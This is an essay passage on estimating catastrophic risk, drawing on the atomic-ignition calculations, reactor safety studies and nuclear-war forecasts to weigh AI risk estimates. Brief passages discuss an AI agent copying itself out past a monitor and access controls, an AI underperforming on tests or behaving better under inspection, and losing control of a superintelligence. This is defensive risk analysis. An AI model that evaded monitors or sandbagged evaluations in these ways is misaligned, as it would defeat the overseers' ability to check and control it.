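Yudkowsky collected many of these biases in a 2008 book chapter, *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*. One is *availability*, the tendency to judge an event as likely if examples come to mind easily. People have no human extinction to remember, so availability could make them underestimate the risk. Films about killer robots, or any vivid story of how AI takes over, could make them overestimate it.

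Another is *scope neglect*. In one experiment, people were willing to pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000, and $88 to save 200,000. This is good evidence that our concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of deaths. It is much weaker evidence about how we judge probability, so it bears more on how much people would pay to prevent extinction than on their p(doom).

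Optimism bias may instead lead people who build AI to underestimate the chance that their own project ends badly. The psychologist Neil Weinstein found in 1980 that students thought themselves less likely than their classmates to suffer most misfortunes. But wishful thinking doesn't explain all the answers in the 2023 survey. Among researchers who expected AI to do more good than harm, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among those who expected more harm than good, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

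Conformity could raise estimates at a summit on AI safety, where someone may be embarrassed to say 1%, or lower them in a sceptical university department, where someone may be embarrassed to say 30%. Saeri and colleagues collected answers anonymously over three rounds, partly to limit the influence of high-status experts. But the experts could see one another's answers between rounds, so some may still have moved their answers towards the group's.

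Yudkowsky ended the chapter by warning that every uncomfortable truth will look like the product of some bias. A critic should therefore first show that the other person has made a factual error, and if there isn't one, the psychology hardly matters. This warning applies to everyone discussed here, including Yudkowsky.

### What a motive can and can't show

Financial interests may also shape what people say about the risk. Critics accuse AI companies of profiting from fear, because it makes their products seem powerful and encourages strict rules that would burden smaller rivals. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the argument about rules in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. Andreessen invests in AI companies himself, so he is open to the opposite charge, that the industry profits from reassurance because calm customers and governments let it grow. Both motives are plausible,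 but neither charge comes with evidence of what these people would say if they had nothing to gain.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is very dangerous. A disinterested expert would issue a warning 80% of the time if it is and 20% of the time if it isn't, so hearing the warning should raise the listener's estimate to 31%. An executive who profits from fear might issue the warning 90% of the time if AI is very dangerous and 80% of the time if it isn't, so that warning should raise the estimate only to 11%. The executive's motive makes the warning very weak evidence, but it gives the listener no reason to go below 10%. Similarly, reassurance from an investor who profits from calm should lower the estimate only slightly, and the investor's motive is no reason to raise it.

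A motive should lower our trust in a person's word, and this matters more the more we rely on that word. We rely on it heavily when Hubinger says "more than 10%" without showing the steps. Anyone can check Carlsmith's six premises, so we can judge their strength regardless of who paid for them.

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also support work on AI safety, funded AI Impacts' 2023 survey. AI Impacts says that such funding was easy to get without having to please anyone, and that much of it went to paying respondents, which makes the sample less biased. Readers can check the results because the questions and anonymised answers are public, but they have to trust that the organisers chose the questions fairly. A sceptic could reasonably ask for a second survey by people with different funders.

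## The calculation that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere

Many of the people who estimate the risk from AI also build AI systems. Physicists were in a similar position in 1942, when one of them suggested that the atomic bomb they were planning might destroy all life on Earth. They answered with a calculation that people now often cite as a model for assessing the risk from AI.

### Teller's question

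The physicists had met at Berkeley to discuss a fission bomb, which releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. Edward Teller was already interested in a more powerful bomb that would use the heat from a fission bomb to start fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei can fuse too, so Teller asked whether a fission bomb might start a reaction that heated the surrounding air enough to keep spreading.

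J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train east to tell Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory, that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates the trip to the summer of 1942, while Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives July 1943. By Compton's account, he and Oppenheimer concluded that they needed more experiments to be sure.

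Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion in stars, worked on the problem at Berkeley and found some unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that he had found ignition "just incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Bethe's estimate depended on theory.

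At the Trinity test in July 1945, the first of an atomic bomb, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe said he worried only that the bomb might not go off. The calculation itself is better evidence of how well the physicists had reasoned than the world's survival, which is as weak a test here as it is for p(doom) estimates.

### Heat gained and heat lost

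Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report in August 1946, a year after Trinity. A fire goes out if it loses heat faster than it produces it, so they compared the two rates for hot air at a wide range of temperatures.

The heat comes from the fusion of nitrogen nuclei. These nuclei repel one another because they all have a positive charge, so they rarely fuse unless they collide very fast, which requires an extremely high temperature. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller chose to exaggerate the danger wherever they were unsure. They didn't know how often fast collisions lead to fusion, so they assumed that all of them do. They also assumed that each fusion releases 17.7 million electronvolts, the most that any of the likely reactions could give, and that all of this energy stays in the air nearby.

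Radiation carries the heat away. At these temperatures, air breaks up into nuclei and loose electrons. The nuclei pass energy to the electrons, which emit X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes without heating the next layer of air enough to burn.

The report's *safety factor* is the rate of loss divided by the rate of gain. If it is above 1, the reaction dies out. The factor was above 1 at every temperature, but fell as the temperature rose. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) includes a note by Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, who gives the lowest value as about 1.6. Wellerstein says the three physicists found this uncomfortably low, given how much they didn't know.

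The safety factor fell to 1.6 only at about 100 billion degrees, and no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. Fusion produces fast nuclei that travel a long way, and they stop helping the reaction if they leave the hot region. The three physicists calculated that a bomb would therefore have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius, which would take over a million times as much energy as the Trinity bomb released. In a ball that large, the escaping radiation would also take extra energy from the electrons, which would increase the safety factor.

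Bethe (1946) had already given the public a simpler argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The air or water around an atomic bomb reaches about a million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is about 20 million degrees, and even there the important nuclear reactions take millions of years.

The secret report ended by saying that it could not rule out a "less simple mode of burning", and it called for more work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". Bethe publicly conceded that some scientists might see a remote chance of an error in the theory itself.

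The report's great strength is that it used a value that was almost certainly too high, rather than a best guess, for the least certain number in its fusion calculation. It still found that the reaction would die out.

### Later measurements and calculations

According to an article from Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Alexander Zucker designed and built a particle accelerator there in the early 1950s, and he and Harry Reynolds used it to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. The rate was lower than the 1946 report had assumed. Before the first hydrogen bomb test in 1952, Teller asked a group under the physicist Gregory Breit to redo the calculation from first principles. According to Wellerstein, the group found some better methods but reached essentially the same conclusion.

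These checks were worthwhile because the bombs were getting much bigger. Trinity released the energy of about 20,000 tons of TNT. The largest bomb ever tested, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, released 2,500 times as much.

In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived the fear in the *Bulletin*, and the US government asked the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory to look at it again. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, by the laboratory's director (Batzel, 1975), reported new computer calculations, with assumptions that exaggerated the danger even more than those in the 1946 report. They assumed a bomb over seven times as powerful as the Tsar Bomba and made nitrogen fuse far more easily than it does. The reaction in the air still stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. For the sea, the calculations assumed over 100 times the real amount of deuterium, a heavy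 form of hydrogen that fuses relatively easily. Fusion in the water added only 0.006% to the bomb's energy.

Weaver and Wood (1979), in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, then worked out the conditions any such reaction would need to spread. They proved that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans can sustain one "under any circumstances". They calculated that a reaction could spread through the sea only if it contained 20 times as much deuterium and someone set off a bomb at least 400,000 times as powerful as the Tsar Bomba.

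In an interview for Web of Stories, Teller said that later measurements and calculations had improved the assurance from "one in a million" to "one in many trillions", but nobody had that extra assurance in 1945.

### Did Compton set a threshold?

According to a popular story, Compton allowed the Trinity test only because the calculated risk of destroying the world was below a fixed limit. The story comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage, in which Compton says he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than "approximately three in one million", and Buck adds that the calculated figure was slightly lower.

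Many later writers give the limit as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Both of Horgan's articles do so, as does PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*.

Bethe denied that there had ever been such a number. He wrote in reply to Dudley that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and added, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Nautilus points out that many of Compton's remarks in Buck's article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place.

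The physicists' written arguments support Bethe on this point. His 1946 article and the secret report both compare rates of heating and cooling, and neither gives a probability that the atmosphere would ignite. To turn a safety factor of 1.6 into a probability, someone would have to judge how likely the calculation was to be wrong by that much.

But Bethe's later certainty isn't a reliable guide to what people thought in 1945. Time quoted him telling a Senate committee after the war that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", which is weaker than "simply impossible". Wellerstein suspects that Bethe had grown tired of the subject and played down the concern that remained at the time. Teller's "one in a million" also suggests that some physicists talked about the risk as odds. Buck's figure may therefore reflect an informal expression of confidence, but it probably didn't come from a calculation.

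### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even if the physicists had calculated a risk of three in a million, it would not have been the right credence to hold. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain that a calculated risk is the probability of disaster *if the argument behind it is sound*. To allow for model uncertainty, they add the risk if it isn't:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

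X is the disaster, A means that the argument is sound, and P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. Suppose P(X|A) is 3 in a million, the chance of a serious flaw in the argument is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of disaster if there is a flaw is 1 in 100. The possibility that the argument is sound then contributes just under 3 in a million to the risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 10 in a million, for a total of about 13 in a million. More than three-quarters of the risk comes from the possible flaw. If the argument concluded that disaster was impossible, the total would still be 10 in a million.

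This is why extremely small calculated risks mean little by themselves, since nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who had studied the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, spoke of a chance below 1 in 10⁴⁰ that it would create a disastrous black hole.

Ord and colleagues sort mistakes into three kinds. The *theory* may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without knowing that radioactivity heats it. The *model*, which applies the theory to a particular case, may leave something out. Or the *calculation* may be wrong, as when engineers lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. For a rough idea of how common serious errors are, they cite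 an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals.

Designers at Los Alamos expected the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model ignored what one form of lithium in the bomb would do. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. An error that large in the 1946 report could have eliminated a safety factor of 1.6. The other part of the argument offered better protection than the physicists' skill, because its margin was so wide that such an error would have made little difference. Even the energy of a million Trinity bombs was not enough to ignite the atmosphere.

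The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is harder to estimate, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Physicists had put the risk that a collider at Brookhaven in New York would destroy the Earth below 2 in a billion per year, partly because natural collisions in space had never done so. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this argument ignored the observer selection effect, which is that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected limit was lower, at one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not led the physicists to underestimate the danger.

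One objection to this method is that a flaw could also mean the risk is lower than calculated. That is true of middling estimates, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion. Another objection is that the method would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out.

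Independent arguments reduce the danger of a flaw. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. In the example above, that would cut the risk from flaws from 10 in a million to 1 in 100 million. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used this approach. The first argument was that any tiny black hole would evaporate. If that was wrong, a stable black hole could be dangerous only if it quickly lost its electric charge, which known physics suggests it couldn't do. If stable black holes kept their charge, the ones made by natural collisions would already have done harm. If the argument about charge was wrong too, the long lives of dense stars showed that such black holes would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth. Bethe also used stars as a second argument, but he warned that physicists'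 knowledge of the temperatures inside them was itself partly theoretical.

### Tegmark's "Compton constant"

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who now works on AI, wants AI companies to make a similar calculation before they release a superintelligence. In a 2025 paper with three students, he proposed that they estimate the "Compton constant", which he defines as the probability "that we will lose control over" the superintelligence. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that he had calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

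One clear advantage of the proposal is that a company that publishes a calculation has to show its assumptions, so critics can attack the weakest one. PC Gamer quotes Tegmark: "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'." He also wants several companies to do the calculation, so that their agreement puts pressure on governments. But their agreement would be weak evidence if they all used the same model, and they all have an interest in a low answer. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess a risk and another argue that the danger is real, with the two teams repeatedly criticising each other's work.

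The name is misleading, because Compton probably never had such a number and the probability wouldn't be constant. It would depend on how a company built and guarded its system. The 90% also applies only if someone builds a highly advanced AI, and people could lose control of one without everyone dying.

More importantly, a 90% chance of losing control is a different kind of result from the physicists'. They tried to show that ignition could not happen even under exaggerated assumptions. If they had failed, they would not have shown that the air would burn, because they assumed a higher fusion rate than the real one. Similarly, if a company can't prove that it will keep control of a superintelligence, that doesn't show a 90% chance of losing control.

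To get a percentage, someone has to estimate how often the safeguards would fail. Nobody can measure this on a superintelligence, so the estimate has to rely on evidence from weaker systems or judgement. Allowing for the chance that the model is wrong would probably lower a figure as high as 90%.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough probabilities for AI. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large trials to rely on either, and people who manage risks often have to work with experts' imprecise judgements. That is a good reason to listen to warnings based on rough probabilities, but it doesn't give them the authority of the 1946 calculation.

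### What could play the part of physics?

An equivalent calculation for AI would set a limit on the danger that holds even if researchers are wrong about most of the details. They could look for such a limit in three places.

The first is the system's abilities. Researchers could assume the worst about an AI's aims, much as the physicists assumed that every fast collision led to fusion, and show that it still couldn't overpower people. This can work for weak systems. But the safety margin shrinks as AI improves, just as the physicists' safety factor fell with temperature, and there may be none left for a superintelligence. An AI's abilities are also harder to measure than the behavior of nitrogen, because an AI might deliberately do badly on a test.

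Another possible limit is on what the AI can reach. An AI on an isolated computer that can only answer "yes" or "no" to mathematical questions has few ways to do harm, however clever it is. But companies want agents that use the internet, write software and talk to millions of people. Each of these abilities gives the AI more ways to act, and nobody has a complete list of what it could do with them. The physicists had a much easier task, because air contains only a few kinds of nuclei and they could check the possible reactions one by one.

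The third would be a theory of training that predicts an AI's aims. It would have to predict how the system will behave in situations its developers never tested, and show how far wrong that prediction could be. Researchers could check such a theory on small systems first, as Zucker and Reynolds checked the assumptions about nitrogen. No such theory exists yet, but one would come closest to answering Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument depends on the claim that training produces aims nobody intended.

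Even with a good limit, AI developers would have to repeat the analysis for each more capable system. Bethe wrote in 1946 that a detailed study of an improved bomb's particular features would be "absolutely essential" before anyone tested it. An analysis of an AI system would be most useful if it included the conditions under which its assurance would no longer hold, as Weaver and Wood's did for the oceans.

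## Estimating the odds of reactor accidents and nuclear war

Engineers estimate how often a nuclear reactor will melt down using a method called *probabilistic risk assessment*. They cannot rule out a meltdown, as the physicists of 1946 tried to rule out a bomb igniting the air, because enough equipment might always fail at once. Researchers have also tried the method on nuclear war. Reactors are the easier case, and researchers can now compare the forecasts for them with a record of accidents, which they cannot do for estimates of extinction.

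### Event trees and fault trees

An *event tree* starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. A *fault tree* starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. According to Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Bell Labs engineers created fault trees in 1962 for American ballistic missiles and illustrated them with a household water heater.

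Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the core melts if the emergency cooling then fails. The emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of not starting. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, so the core melts this way once in 10 million years. But both pumps can also fail for the same reason, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. If they depend on one power supply that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dead, the cooling fails about eleven times as often, and the core melts about once in 900,000 years.

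The trees also help engineers decide what to fix. In this example, adding a third pump would cut the risk by about 9%, while adding a second, independent power supply would cut it by about 91%. The power supply would still be the better choice even if the failure rates of the pumps and the supply were both wrong by a factor of two.

Early estimates of reactor risk varied enormously. In the 1960s, one estimate for the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, found only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. Another gave odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. General Electric claimed that the odds of a reactor failing to shut down when it should were below 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the commission, complained of "fake probabilities". Other experts put the odds of the same failure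 between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Wellock mentions a West German reactor in which the shutdown relays had all been disabled by the same defect.

### The 1975 study and its critics

The commission hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to direct a full assessment, which took about 60 people three years. A new regulator, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, inherited the project and published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and allowed that its accident probabilities could be five times too high or too low. It also calculated that, with 100 reactors, the average American would have a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of an early death from a reactor accident, compared with 1 in 2 million for lightning.

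At the time, American reactors of this kind had run for only about 200 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without melting any fuel. That record alone could rule out only fuel-melting rates above about 1.5% a year per reactor. The argument that the rate was lower than that came from the trees.

In 1977 the regulator asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review Rasmussen's study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and wanted the regulator to use it more. But they couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and they thought the error bounds were "greatly understated". Rasmussen's team often had too little data and could not properly quantify common-cause failures. The reviewers also doubted the team's conclusion that fires and earthquakes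 added almost nothing to the risk. But the team also gave no credit for workers' ability to improvise, which would have lowered the estimated risk and had helped during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

Lewis and colleagues pointed out that nobody can list every possible accident, so analysts can only try to show that the ones they left out add little to the risk. Frank von Hippel, a member of the group, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in an accident rate well below the limit set by experience. The Union of Concerned Scientists later objected that reactor risk studies assume no design faults, no damage from ageing and full compliance with safety rules, although more than a thousand violations are found each year.

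EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, agreed with most of the review but argued that the 1975 estimates were probably 12 times too high, which would put the odds of a core melt at 1 in 240,000. EPRI also thought the error bars were too small by a factor of 13, so it agreed with the review that Rasmussen's team had been overconfident.

In early 1979 the regulator disavowed the study's executive summary. Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had found that small coolant leaks and operator errors contributed significantly to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's research and rules didn't adequately reflect this finding.

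According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history of the project, the official inquiries after the accident called for more risk assessment. By 1982 the regulator's chairman considered it important for licensing, new designs and deciding what to inspect. The accident supported the original study's account of how cores melt, but not its estimate of a 1 in 20,000 chance of a meltdown per reactor per year. American plants had run for about 400 reactor-years by the time of the accident, so at that rate there was only about a 2% chance that a core would already have melted.

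### How the estimate compares with the record

The table uses rounded operating totals and counts only severe meltdowns at commercial power plants, so it leaves out smaller accidents at a few early reactors of other designs. Rasmussen's team studied light-water reactors, which use ordinary water for cooling.

| Reactors | Melted cores | Reactor-years, roughly | Melts per reactor-year | Melts expected at 1 in 20,000 |
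|---|---|---|---|---|
| US light-water | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.25 |
| Light-water worldwide | 4 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,750 | 0.75 |
| All commercial | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 |

The worldwide rate of core melts is about five times the 1975 estimate, at the edge of the range the team allowed. But three of the five melted cores were at Fukushima in Japan, where a single earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power for their cooling in 2011. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, there would have been less than a 1% chance of four or more independent melts at light-water reactors. The chance of two or more separate accidents would have been 17%, so the record is much weaker evidence against the estimate if Fukushima counts as one accident. Fukushima was a common-cause failure that began with an earthquake, and the reviewers had found in 1978 that the estimate was weak on both common-cause failures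 and earthquakes.

The comparison is rough because the plants differ. The fifth core was at Chernobyl, a Soviet-designed plant unlike any that Rasmussen's team examined. Many plants also became safer after Three Mile Island, so a single average doesn't show how the risk changed over time. Even so, EPRI's correction looks less accurate than the original estimate. If EPRI's figure of 1 in 240,000 were right, the chance of two separate light-water accidents by now would have been about 1 in 500.

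### What AI researchers can borrow

Lewis and colleagues recommended that where data are inadequate, analysts should still map the sequences that lead to an accident, without being pressed to quantify what they can't. That advice suits AI well. For example, a company could ask what would have to go wrong for an AI agent to copy itself to outside computers. The agent would have to try, a monitoring system would have to miss the attempt, and the access controls would have to fail to block it. If the monitor is a copy of the same AI model, the flaw that leads the agent to try may also lead the monitor to overlook the attempt, just as two pumps on one power supply can fail together. Even without knowing any of the probabilities, the company can see that it needs a different monitor.

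The probabilities this method needs are much harder to estimate for AI. Engineers know what a reactor's parts are and have failure rates from thousands of similar pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable data on how often a highly capable AI would seek power. Unlike a valve, such an AI might also look for routes to disaster that engineers had missed, or behave better during an inspection.

Security at nuclear sites is a closer comparison, because it has to stop people who are trying to get past it. The National Academies' *The Use of Risk Assessment for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) warns that intruders may exploit a weakness no assessor thought of, and that everyday security often differs from security during an inspection. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through three alarmed fences at the Y-12 weapons plant and reached a building that held enough uranium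 for thousands of bombs. The site had combined its new alarm system with the old one to save money, and false alarms had risen about tenfold. It is easier for analysts to judge which of two sites is better protected than to estimate the chance of a break-in at either.

### Estimates of nuclear war

People who lived through the same crisis have disagreed widely about how close it came to war. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy said he had put the odds that the Soviet Union would go to war between one in three and even. Years later his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk at no more than 1 in 100. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, thinks one could argue for either figure even with what historians know now.

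Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known for his work on cryptography, applied the reactor method to a future crisis of this kind. *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (Hellman 2012) divides the path to full-scale war into four steps. Hellman counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, a rate of 6% a year. He estimated that each had about a one-in-three chance of causing a major crisis, and that a major crisis had a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.2% to 1% chance each year that a nuclear weapon is used. After including the fourth step, from first use to full-scale war, Hellman put the risk of full-scale war at 0.02% to 0.5% a year.

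Three events are very little data, and a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 17% a year could plausibly have produced them. The later steps are mostly judgement. The calculation also covers only one route to war. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, prefers a simpler argument that puts the total risk at around 1% a year.

The largest survey is by Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* They asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% in a sample of the American public. The table converts these and some earlier estimates to yearly rates.

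| Who | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat | 0.68% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack anywhere | 2.2% |
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war after a Cuba-like crisis | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Hellman, 2020 | Full-scale war by any route | about 1% |
| Nuclear experts in the 2022 tournament | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity | 0.11% |
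| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity | 0.05% |
| Experts, 2024 | 10 million nuclear deaths | about 0.25% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 10 million nuclear deaths | about 0.05% |

Some of the variation arises because the estimates cover different events. But when both groups estimated the probability of the same event in 2024, the experts' estimate was five times the superforecasters'. So there is a large gap between the two groups even for a danger that people have studied for eighty years, and not only for AI.

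Medians can hide even larger disagreements. When the 2005 survey asked about a nuclear attack within ten years, individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Scouras also compares two quantitative analyses of nuclear terrorism. One gave a 29% chance of a terrorist nuclear explosion within a decade, and the other gave less than one in a million per attempt. He notes that intuitive estimates tend to be either 1% or 50%, which suggests that people can't make fine distinctions on this question.

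### What happens when experts estimate each step

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops in which 36 nuclear specialists, forecasters and other experts considered hypothetical crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance that it would escalate from each level of violence to the next, up to a nuclear attack on a US state.

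For one crisis with China, the highest and lowest estimates of such an attack differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once every second, one participant's figures implied an attack after about 11 seconds, and another's implied one after over 2,000 times the age of the universe. Much of this spread comes from multiplying the estimates for each step, since a tenfold difference at each of five steps becomes a 100,000-fold difference in the product. Participants who gave the smallest numbers probably meant little more than "this won't happen", but the disagreement is still huge without those numbers. Specialists in nuclear policy were no more or less worried than the other participants.

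Most participants said in discussion that they were very unsure how a crisis would unfold, but they gave confident estimates. On average they gave one route a 70% to 75% chance of being taken if the crisis ended in an attack on a US state, yet they named at least five different routes for every crisis. AI forecasters who split the path to catastrophe into steps may be just as overconfident about the path.

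The participants agreed much more on where reducing risk would help most. By their estimates, the best time to intervene was late in a conflict, especially after someone had used a nuclear weapon, but they struggled to think of practical ways to do so. The Carnegie Endowment therefore suggests paying more attention to an earlier step, when a country first puts its nuclear forces on alert. As with reactors, the analysis was more useful for choosing what to work on than for estimating the total risk.

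Hellman had called for scientific bodies to study the failure rate of nuclear deterrence. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory credits that proposal with leading to a study that Congress ordered from the National Academies, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). The committee did not produce the number Hellman wanted, and concluded that an estimate of the overall risk "may have little or no policy relevance" because there is so little direct evidence. The report still recommends risk analysis for narrower questions, such as how likely a detector at a border crossing is to pick up radioactive material.

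### Prophecies that did not come true

In 1960 the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow told American scientists, "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off." He called this a certainty. By 1970, no nuclear weapon had exploded except in tests, so his prediction looks plainly wrong.

Snow's prediction is more qualified in the full text of *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. He offered a choice between disaster and restricting nuclear weapons, beginning with an agreement to stop testing them. He called disaster certain only if there was no such agreement, the arms race accelerated and other countries joined in. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests except underground, so Snow could say that his condition was never met.

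That defence only partly works. Underground tests continued, the arms race accelerated anyway, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Most of what Snow feared would lead to disaster happened without the disaster following. He also claimed that if enough countries make enough of these weapons, some will eventually go off. He set no deadline for that claim, so no period of peace can refute it.

Some later warnings included probabilities. In 2004 the political scientist Graham Allison and the former defence secretary William Perry each gave about a 50% chance of a terrorist nuclear explosion within a decade. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of such an explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year. None has happened. This is only weak evidence against the 50% estimates, but it is stronger evidence against Garwin's, which implied only an 11% chance of getting through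 the next ten years without an explosion.

### How much 81 years of peace can show

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The table shows how likely that was at three constant levels of risk.

| Risk of nuclear war per year | Chance of none in 81 years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 92% |

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is strong evidence against an annual risk of 10%, but it barely separates 1% from 0.1%. This long a peace is 2.1 times as likely at 0.1% as at 1%, so someone who thought the two rates equally plausible in 1945 should now give 0.1% a probability of about 68%. Reaching ten-to-one odds in favour of 0.1% would take about 254 years of peace from 1945, until 2199. The difference matters because, over a century, a 1% annual risk adds up to a 63% chance of war, and a 0.1% risk to less than 10%.

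Hellman rejects an annual risk of 10% because there has been no full-scale nuclear war so far. He rejects 0.1% because it would mean that current policies could last about 1,000 years before such a war, which leaves 1% as the nearest power of ten. His rejection of 0.1% rests on intuition rather than the historical record, though he says that most of the roughly 1,000 people he informally asked shared that intuition. The record is fully compatible with estimates near 0.05%, like the superforecasters'.

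### Near misses

To narrow the range, researchers look at occasions when nuclear war nearly happened. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* compares each year to a coin toss, with tails meaning no war, and every toss so far has landed on tails. If war came close in some of those years, as when a coin teeters on its edge before falling, the risk was probably higher than the tails alone would indicate.

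His example is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had a perfect safety record until July 2000. Then a tyre burst on the runway and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. Concorde's tyres had been failing 10 to 100 times as often as other airliners' tyres, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. The first two steps of the accident had happened repeatedly, so an analyst could have seen the danger before anyone died.

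The Cuban crisis included several such steps. American destroyers dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one of the crew, the captain ordered his men to arm it before another officer talked him out of it. Kennedy's advisers also discussed invading Cuba without knowing that Soviet troops there had battlefield nuclear weapons.

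Turning these events into probabilities is much harder than counting burst tyres. Hellman suggests that the submarine crew had about a 25% chance of firing the torpedo, partly because one of the two officers wanted to fire it. That is a sample of two people, and the story depends on a crew member's recollection. A near miss is also evidence that something stopped the accident. If an officer would nearly always have objected, the danger was much smaller than 25%.

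The long peace also limits how dangerous the near misses can have been. If there had been 20 of them, each with an independent 25% chance of starting a nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war every time would have been only 0.3%. Either people were extraordinarily lucky or most of the incidents were less dangerous than that.

### Can survivors learn from having survived?

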